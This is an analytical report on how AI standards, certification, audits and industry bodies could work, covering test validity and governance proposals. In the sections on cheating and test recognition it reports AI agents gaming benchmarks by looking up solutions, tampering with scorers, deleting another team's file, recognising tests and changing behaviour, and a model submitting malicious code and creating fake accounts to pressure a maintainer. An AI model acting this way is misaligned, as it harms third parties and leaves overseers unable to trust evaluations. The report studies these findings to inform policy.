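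An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government had published no criteria developers could test a model against before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

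Advocates of standards see this as a result of having none. Anthropic's customers lost access to the models for 19 days, and a business that had built a product on one of them could not have predicted the interruption. With a published threshold and a list of acceptable safeguards, Anthropic could have run the tests beforehand, and its customers could have asked for the results. Other developers now have to guess what might lead the government to intervene. A company that is unsure whether its supplier's model will be available next month has good reason to choose an older model or wait.

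This is a reasonable interpretation, but one episode can't show that a standard would have led to faster deployment. A strict standard might have kept the models off the market much longer than 19 days. If officials were worried about an ability that nobody had foreseen, a standard written earlier would not have covered it. The government could also have used export controls against a model that met every published requirement, since a technical standard doesn't override national security powers.

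An ordinary standards body also could not have written criteria quickly enough to respond to the problem. ISO and IEC normally allow 12 weeks just for the vote on whether to begin a project, more than four times as long as the models were unavailable. An agency could publish interim criteria more quickly. Comparing several releases from before and after it published them, with a record of how long each model waited and why, would give better evidence of how the criteria affect delays.

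### Measured effects of rules and standards

Economists have measured the effects of the GDPR more carefully than those of any AI standard. Several studies compare European firms with American ones before and after the law took effect, to exclude changes common to both regions. The Productivity Commission's review of this research reports that, relative to the United States, European firms reduced their data storage by 26 per cent and investment in technology ventures fell by 24 per cent. The profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points. Another study found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved.

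These large effects make the sceptics' concern about cost hard to dismiss, but they are less useful for predicting what a technical standard would do. The GDPR is a compulsory law that covers almost every organisation handling personal data, with heavy fines for violations. A voluntary standard for one type of triage tool would affect far fewer companies. The figures also mainly measure the law's downsides. Its drafters may have wanted some of the fall in data storage, and a count of missing apps doesn't show how many would have misused people's data. The commission adds that most of the evidence is short-term, so the effects may have shrunk as firms adapted. Because many American firms also had to comply, the comparison may understate some effects.

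Standards and regulation may affect innovation differently. In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (2017), Blind, Petersen and Riillo used a large survey of German companies to study how efficiently firms innovate. In highly uncertain markets, they found that regulation was associated with lower efficiency and formal standards with higher efficiency. They found the reverse in more predictable markets.

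AI is an uncertain market, so this result favours voluntary standards over early legislation. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the survey covered many kinds of formal standards, including compatibility standards, which companies usually want anyway. A safety limit that keeps some products off the market could have a different effect.

International comparisons don't help much either. The Productivity Commission calculated in December 2025 that countries and US states with broad AI laws produced about 35 per cent of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while those with no AI-specific law produced 49 per cent. The United States had no federal AI law and attracted by far the most investment, but it also had the largest AI companies. Australia had no such law either, and its businesses seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than those in comparable countries.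 The commission says it is unsure how much of the difference is due to policy.

Some of the delay in high-stakes uses of AI would exist even without AI-specific rules. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work because organisations need time to change how they operate and to learn where a system fails. They think some of this caution is justified. One of their examples is a tool from Epic, an American health records company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One of its signals was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor already suspected an infection.

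If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a standard can remove only part of the delay, because hospitals would still have to retrain nurses and reorganise wards. It could still shorten the time each hospital spends finding out that a product doesn't work. A standard could have required testing the sepsis tool on records from hospitals that had no role in developing it, using only information available before a doctor had acted. This would have delayed the tool's sale, but it would probably also have exposed the problem before the tool reached patients.

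## Whether anyone can verify that an AI system meets a standard

Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A test can give the same score every time and still be invalid. Epic's sepsis tool scored well in the company's own tests partly by detecting that doctors already suspected an infection, so the score overstated the tool's ability to spot one itself.

Every requirement proposed for AI standards depends on a valid test. A limit on wrong refunds requires a way to count them, and a capability threshold requires a way to measure what a model can do. Somebody has to test the controls listed in a risk register. Even a mathematical proof about a battery depends on measurements of wind and demand. If the test is bad, a developer can meet the standard's limit without making anyone safer.

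### Unrealistic tasks and weak tests

The tasks in a test may differ from the work the system will do. Suppose a retailer's agent gets 1 per cent of simple questions wrong and 10 per cent of complicated ones. A test in which nine questions in ten are simple gives an error rate of 1.9 per cent. If half of the customers' questions are complicated, the real rate is 5.5 per cent. The agent would pass a test that allows 2 per cent errors, then make almost three times that many in use. Drafters can require tests to use a sample of real conversations, but a new product has no conversations to sample.

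An AI agent can also have help during a test that it wouldn't have in real work. NIST calls one form of this "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information that wouldn't exist in the setting the test imitates. For example, an agent asked to fix a known bug in public software might find the fix that programmers have already published.

Cheating can badly distort a model's test scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions. Instructions forbidding this helped, and the strictest cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed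 tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when given an instruction not to cheat.

Such cheating makes a product look better than it is when tested against a performance requirement, but it can make a model look more dangerous than it is when tested against a capability threshold. Overstating the danger is a safer mistake than understating it.

Weak testing can make a model look safer than it is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's ability and couldn't find one. The model succeeded at some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and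 information from Anthropic. If a standard cleared any model that failed a fixed set of tasks, someone would have to write and check harder tasks every few months.

Developers can also train a model to the test, deliberately or not. If the recall questions in a standard are public, a supplier's agent may memorise the answers and still fail when a new heater is recalled. Secret questions prevent memorising, but the model may instead learn what a grader rewards. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' published tests of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended). Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

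### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026 includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios are spread over 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

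| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A gap of more than 60 percentage points is hard to explain by chance or by the choice of scenarios, so a buyer could reasonably use these results to rule out the worst models for unsupervised work. The small gaps are much weaker evidence of a difference between models. The whole difference between Sol and Astra could come from a single scenario in which Sol cheated 7.5 percentage points more often, even if the two cheated equally often in the other 24.

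A pass mark of 5 per cent would be riskier than it looks, because each score is an average over the scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent and pass. If the retailer's agent faced that scenario every day, it would cheat every day. A standard could add a limit for each scenario, but that would need far more runs, because five clean runs are compatible with a cheating rate as high as 45 per cent, by the calculation that gives the 3/n rule.

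Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from fully judging whether the scenarios resemble their own work. If a certifier used these scenarios, buyers would have to trust Gray Swan as well as the certifier.

A good score on one test may also be a poor guide to results on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. The later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. These results are compatible because the versions and the tests differ and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. But neither test alone would justify a certificate for "trustworthy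 agents".

### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model's behaviour relies on the model acting the same way in real use. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found that, when asked, every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use. AISI calls this an important limitation because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour.

The July incident at AISI, in which agents left their assigned task and acted against real people, led to a closer study of this problem. AISI's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs of the cyber test across several models. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure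 its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

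AISI (2026) found in October that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested, which makes the drop in attacks hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the drop came from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

A model's ability to recognise tests can determine whether it meets a standard. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 2 per cent when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 11 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is 3.8 per cent. Under a standard that allows at most 5 per cent, the first version fails and the second passes, although both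 would misbehave in 20 per cent of runs in real use.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things to a target it believes is imaginary that it would avoid if it believed the target was real. A developer might therefore ask an assessor to discount a bad result. Järviniemi and colleagues instead recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because the people were real and the model's belief that they were imaginary did not protect them.

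A standard could therefore let an assessor refuse a certificate because of bad behaviour in a simulated test, but require more evidence than good behaviour in that test to grant one. The assessor could also report separately on the runs in which the model mentioned being tested. That would help only partly, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

### What METR could not rule out

Developers have to combine such imperfect tests into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer did not intend. One of the report's eight main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim by combining four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and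 its tests of the current ones. Each argument alone concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderately strong arguments can together make a strong one if they fail for different reasons. But if earlier models also recognised when they were being tested, Anthropic's experience with those models and its tests of current ones could both be misleading for the same reason. The limitations listed in the report include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that they have stronger hidden abilities.

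METR reviewed this argument in October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

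The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, the review shows that a pass mark such as "the chance of severe misalignment must be below one in 10,000" would be impossible to apply at present, because neither the developer nor the reviewers had a method that could produce the number. A rule based on a model's limited ability would be easier to apply, but passing it would give no assurance about the model's more capable successor.

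Even with better access, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models in use on 15 July might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A standard therefore needs either a sharper threshold or a rule for doubtful cases.

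### The frontier auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system for giving outsiders this kind of access. Auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with their own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI or sell certification, including UL Solutions, so their employers could benefit from more demand for audits.

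"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a model might pass every test while the company stores its weights carelessly or uses a more dangerous model internally. Auditors might need access to staff, the model's inner workings, training details, records of computing use, and minutes of decisions. How much access they need depends on which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit aims for.

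| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company chooses to supply | Mainly how a particular system performs | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
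| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at AAL-2 might confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, that managers saw the bad results, and that staff could not copy the model's weights without approval. The auditor could not rule out that the company had hidden a failed test. An auditor at AAL-4, the highest level, could rule that out, but an honest company can still be wrong. If no valid test exists for some danger, even an AAL-4 audit can establish only that the company, like the auditor, does not know whether the system poses that danger.

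One of the proposal's better features is that an audit's result would include its level. Otherwise, two companies could both advertise an "independent audit" even if one's auditor had only read a report and the other's had spent months inside the company. METR's October and November reviews differed in roughly this way.

Brundage and colleagues say the audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it, or as people use it differently. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, check again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring to detect changes in between.

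For the retailer, that could mean a certificate tied to one version of the model, one set of instructions and one list of permissions. If the supplier changes the model every four weeks and each new assessment takes three, the retailer has a valid certificate only a quarter of the time. Automated tests could shorten the gap if the supplier hasn't trained the new version on them.

Confidentiality also makes audits harder for outsiders to check. One proposal would let companies publish shortened or redacted audit reports, with full versions for the board, executives and sometimes regulators. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could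 and could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of its judgement on trust.

Cotra thinks this trust would be premature. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, whereas companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that others can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators too. Shared standards would come once there was enough evidence to write them.

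There is less disagreement about matters that auditors already understand. Whether a company restricts access to its model weights is a factual question that a competent auditor can answer without publishing the security plan. A confidential verdict on whether a model would undermine its developer's control deserves less trust, because the question is scientific and outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

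### Standards for the tests

Separate standards can cover the tests themselves, as the ISO/IEC 42119 series does for AI. One part gives an overview and explains how to apply the international software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. The committee plans further parts on topics including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and generative AI that answers text prompts with text.

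Standards of this kind help testers plan, carry out and document their work. If two laboratories follow the same method, a buyer can compare their results. These standards do not set how many wrong answers a refund agent may give, so that limit has to come from another standard.

A test standard can require the laboratory to explain how it chose the tasks, how many times it ran each one, what tools and how much time it gave the model, and who or what judged the answers. It can also require the laboratory to estimate its own mistakes. Research on cheating by AI models shows why this is needed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that testers usually rely on people or AI judges to detect cheating, and that both can be unreliable. NIST had people confirm every case it reported but accepts that its method may have missed others. AISI checks its automatic monitor against known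 examples of cheating and describes its results as lower limits.

Differences in method can greatly change the measured rate of cheating. Kouremetis mentions that NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the records from one cybersecurity benchmark, whereas he found it in 37.1 per cent of the passes in his own study. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NIST counted all records, Kouremetis counted only passes, and the models differed. A standard definition would have made the comparison possible.

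Efroni's method removes some of the judgement by planting shortcuts in the tasks where a program can detect whether the agent has used them. This gives a reliable count of how often the agent uses those shortcuts. The agent may also find other ways to cheat, so a laboratory would still need people to examine some of the records.

Standards for tests can't solve every validity problem. A committee can require laboratories to report whether a model seemed to recognise a test, but it can't tell them how to build one that no model will recognise. If it fixes a method too early, laboratories may keep using it after models have learned to pass it. Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour between standards bodies and more agile organisations would help with this.

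### When no adequate test exists

People who agree that a test is inadequate may still disagree about what should happen to the product. The strictest option is to refuse a certificate. Under a voluntary standard, the product could stay on sale, and buyers would know that nobody had shown it to be safe in the respect the test was meant to check. Refusal under a compulsory standard would ban the product, and much of the resistance to strict certification concerns this case.

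Refusing to certify a product when current tests are inadequate keeps certificates informative, but a useful product might wait years for a better test. A supplier with no chance of a certificate also has less reason to pay for existing tests.

A narrower certificate avoids some of this cost by covering only what the tests can support. For the retailer's agent, it could cover the limits on which orders the agent can open and how much it can refund, but not the advice it gives.

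A certificate of this kind depends on the restrictions being real, so the assessor has to test them as well as the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. An assessor who relied on the written description would have certified a restriction that did not exist.

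Advocates of monitored release say that real use provides evidence that tests cannot. They argue that the tasks are representative by definition, and that a model able to tell tests from real use will correctly conclude that it is in real use. A retailer could let the agent handle 1 per cent of its 200,000 monthly conversations and compare the results with those of its staff. Common mistakes would appear within days. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would take about five months to appear on average, and the retailer would still have to notice it.

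Developers can find it hard to notice incidents even in their own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three of the four incidents. It had missed a set of records containing the fourth, which dated from January but was discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no others of similar or worse severity, which is reassuring about the final count.

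Monitored release is sensible when people can detect and undo the system's mistakes, such as wrong refunds. It is a poor substitute for testing when the first failure could be catastrophic or the developer has published the weights. In those cases, refusing the certificate or restricting the use is safer, even though some harmless products will lose sales.

If a standard allows monitored release, it should state before the launch what evidence would end the release. The retailer might have to withdraw its agent after a set number of leaked addresses, or if monitoring stopped for more than a day. Otherwise the company would decide how many failures were too many after it had started earning money from the product.

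## Who should write the standard and what compliance should earn

A company that sets its own limit on leaked addresses will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Under a standard, whoever writes it sets the limit. That writer has to understand the technology, revise the tests as models change, resist pressure from developers and have some way to enforce compliance. Every candidate for the job falls short on at least one of these requirements.

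| Author | Knowledge of frontier models | Speed | Independence from developers | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body, such as ISO | Mixed | Usually years | Moderate: many interests take part, but large companies can send more people | None, unless a law or contract cites the standard |
| Industry body | Best | Potentially months | Weak: developers pay for it | Whatever its members agree to, unless a law adds more |
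| Government institute | Good where it can hire, with access to secret intelligence | Fast for guidance, slow for binding rules | Financially strong, but open to political pressure | Whatever lawmakers grant |
| Private certifiers licensed by government | Varies by firm | Potentially months | Moderate: clients pay, but the government can withdraw a licence | They can withdraw a certificate and its benefits |

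Mueller and Yoo prefer private standards mainly because companies employ most of the experts. They cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, which governments can hardly match. They also think regulators learn of advances too late. European officials had spent more than a year drafting the AI Act for single-purpose systems when ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to rewrite the draft. This example is a better argument for industry groups than for ISO, since ISO could easily have made the same mistake during a three-year project.

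Government institutes can do good technical work, as AISI's study of Mythos 5 showed, but politics can disrupt them. The director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring from AI companies protects an institute's independence but excludes many of the people who know frontier models best.

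### Plans for an industry body

The heads of three leading AI companies each want an institution modelled on an existing one. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power from the first day to block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

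In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model and test such models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

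Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months, far more often than ISO revises its standards. He also wants the body to develop secret tests, so that developers can't train their models on them. But he doesn't say who would decide that the tests had proved effective. If the developers decided, they could make the voluntary stage last as long as they liked. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

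The White House considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. That plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times reported on 16 September 2026 in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

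The three companies now plan to go ahead without government oversight. They have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In late September, they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its founders had not announced what it could do to a company that broke the rules. No launch appears to have been made public by early December.

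The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for outside assessors, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The criteria will be modular and cover models, infrastructure and applications, so a retailer could reuse an assessor's evidence about the model and pay only for tests of its own refund agent. This is closer to the original argument for standards than a test for dangerous capabilities is. But OpenAI doesn't say who would choose the pass marks, and shared criteria are of limited use to a buyer without them.

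### Where FINRA's powers come from

FINRA is private, but its power over brokers comes from Congress. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the SEC if their rules met certain conditions, as the Mercatus Center explains. The law also requires brokers to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. The Heritage Foundation (2017) counted 3,895 member firms and pointed out that a firm may not do business if FINRA revokes its membership.

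| | FINRA | An AI body without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires brokers to join | Developers may stay out or leave |
| Rules | Bind every member once the SEC approves them | Bind only companies that agree to them |
| Penalties | Fines, and expulsion from the business | Loss of a certificate, or penalties that members accept by contract |
| Supervision | The SEC can change the rules and hears appeals | No public authority can overrule the body |

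The planned authority would be weakest when a member had the most to gain from ignoring it. Suppose a member's model fails a test, but releasing it is worth $1 billion to the company. Without a law, the company could resign and release the model anyway. It would lose some reputation and perhaps some customers, but it could keep selling. The authority also couldn't require developers outside the group to submit their models.

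Competition law is another obstacle. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the main legal limit on private AI regulation. An agreement on how to measure a jailbreak is unlikely to harm customers, but an agreement by three competitors to delay their next models is much riskier legally because it restricts what customers can buy. Yet Hassabis wants the body he proposes to be able to coordinate a slowdown, and OpenAI's proposal for common limits on development needs similar cooperation.

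Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, describes a partial way round this. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would exempt them from antitrust liability. CAISI could then approve the standards they write. But compulsory membership and binding rules need legislation, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

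A law would have its own problem, because American courts limit how much coercive power Congress can give a private body. In a case brought by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues from this case that the more a private regulator can do to a company, the more closely the government has to supervise it, and that this supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid.

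FINRA's history fits this pattern. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman compared the government's role to keeping a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation by private bodies left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over those bodies' rules and decisions.

The Cato article recommends several smaller bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. The government's cybersecurity agency might oversee the body for cybersecurity, and the health department the one for biology. CAISI would set common minimum requirements. This arrangement suits a model built only for biology, but a general-purpose model might need approval from all of the bodies, and its release would then have to wait for the slowest one.

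### Government testing and California's law

Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's idea in July, but in December the company went further and called for mandatory government testing. Microsoft wants governments to set the safety standards, drawing on existing industry practices, and to keep control of important decisions. Companies and outside assessors would still do much of the testing, with more outside scrutiny as risk increased. Microsoft also wants countries to accept one another's assessments where their methods are equivalent, so developers would not have to repeat the same test in each market.

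Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, agrees that developers should contribute their knowledge but says they must not write the rules alone. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI wants the government to have the final say on standards and penalties, and to check compliance at first because there is no developed market for independent private assessors. Approved private firms could take over some of the checks later.

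Government authority can stop a developer from escaping a standard by resigning from the body that sets it, but an agency that can ban a model may still be unable to tell whether the model is safe. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend admitting this openly, presenting early evaluations as provisional, and certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

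California has chosen a less demanding form of public oversight. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, and government bodies can check what they report. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a way to avoid regulating either too early or too late, because disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

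Much depends on how California applies the law. The Carnegie study lists decisions officials still face, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. Officials will have little to verify if a framework may say only that the company "monitors for serious misuse", but they can compare the company's records with its promise if the framework has to state a detection rate and a maximum delay.

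SB 53 still lets developers decide what safety practices to promise. ARI objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and want stronger arrangements for evaluating models and for informing the government about serious incidents. For a hospital choosing a triage tool, the law's main benefit is indirect. The hospital may learn more about the model's developer, but it still won't know how many urgent patients the tool will miss.

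### What a developer or buyer could gain

The strongest reward for compliance is permission to release, because a developer can't sell a model without it. Requiring permission can also protect people who never chose to use the product. The burden on developers depends partly on timing. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time, unless the developer can prepare for launch during the review. Permission is less useful to a retailer, which would still need to know its agent's error rate before using the model.

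A government can use its contracts to reward compliance without banning anything. Thomas suggests that the US government buy only from developers that follow CAISI-approved standards. He thinks it could require this without a new statute. This could help private buyers too. If a supplier pays $500,000 for an assessment to win a government contract, it can show the same result to a retailer at almost no extra cost, provided the uses are similar. The incentive is weak for a company that sells little to the government, and it doesn't affect someone who downloads an open-weight model.

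Insurance could pass the value of a certificate on to buyers. In the earlier worked example, an insurer that couldn't tell the safer agents from the riskier ones would have to charge about $120,000 to cover either, before its own costs and profit. If a reliable certificate identified the safer agents, the insurer could cover those for about $20,000. A small firm that couldn't survive a $2 million loss could then deploy a certified agent at a known cost.

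Insurers can offer such prices only if they can also predict how courts will divide liability. In the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left American vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes even to get it (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). A technical standard can reduce doubt about how often an agent fails, but it can't by itself determine whether the retailer, the model developer or somebody else has to pay.

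Legal protection would reduce that uncertainty, but it would also weaken the insurer's incentive to check the developer's safeguards. If nobody can sue a developer over its customers' misuse, the developer doesn't need insurance against such lawsuits. Its insurer then has no reason to demand safeguards against misuse, and the certifier has to do all the checking.

### Dean Ball's private regulators

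Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposes such protection in return for private oversight. His plan draws on the idea of regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators that compete for clients. Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described these markets in 2023, and Hadfield (2026) still recommends them as part of the legal groundwork for AI.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies after checking their technical competence and independence. Each publishes its own safety and security standards. A frontier developer may choose one of these bodies, which then certifies it and audits it every year. In return, victims can't sue the developer for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the body can withdraw it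 from a developer that breaks the rules.

Ball expects lawyers to pursue the richest company involved in a case, even if another is more to blame. He also compares AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, although the fraudster used its network. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers can do more to prevent misuse than a phone company can, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to do so.

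Whether the bargain improves safety depends on what courts would do without it. Suppose a developer faces a 5 per cent chance each year that a customer's misuse will cause $400 million of damage, which makes the expected damage $20 million a year. Certification and its required safeguards cost $6 million a year and halve the risk.

| Chance that a court would make the developer pay | Developer's expected cost without safeguards | With safeguards but no legal protection | With safeguards and legal protection |
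|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | $4 million | $8 million | $6 million |
| 50 per cent | $10 million | $11 million | $6 million |
| 80 per cent | $16 million | $14 million | $6 million |

At 20 per cent, the developer does nothing, with or without Ball's scheme. At 80 per cent, it would add the safeguards anyway, so the scheme takes away victims' compensation without making anyone safer. With these figures, the scheme improves safety only from 30 to 60 per cent. A developer that fears unpredictable juries would pay more than the expected cost to avoid them, which would widen the range. Ball considers that unpredictability one of the main faults of the present system.

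Competition among certifiers creates another problem, because developers could look for the most lenient one. Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which strips all its clients of protection. If one client's badly supervised model causes a disaster, the others lose their protection too, so developers have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax.

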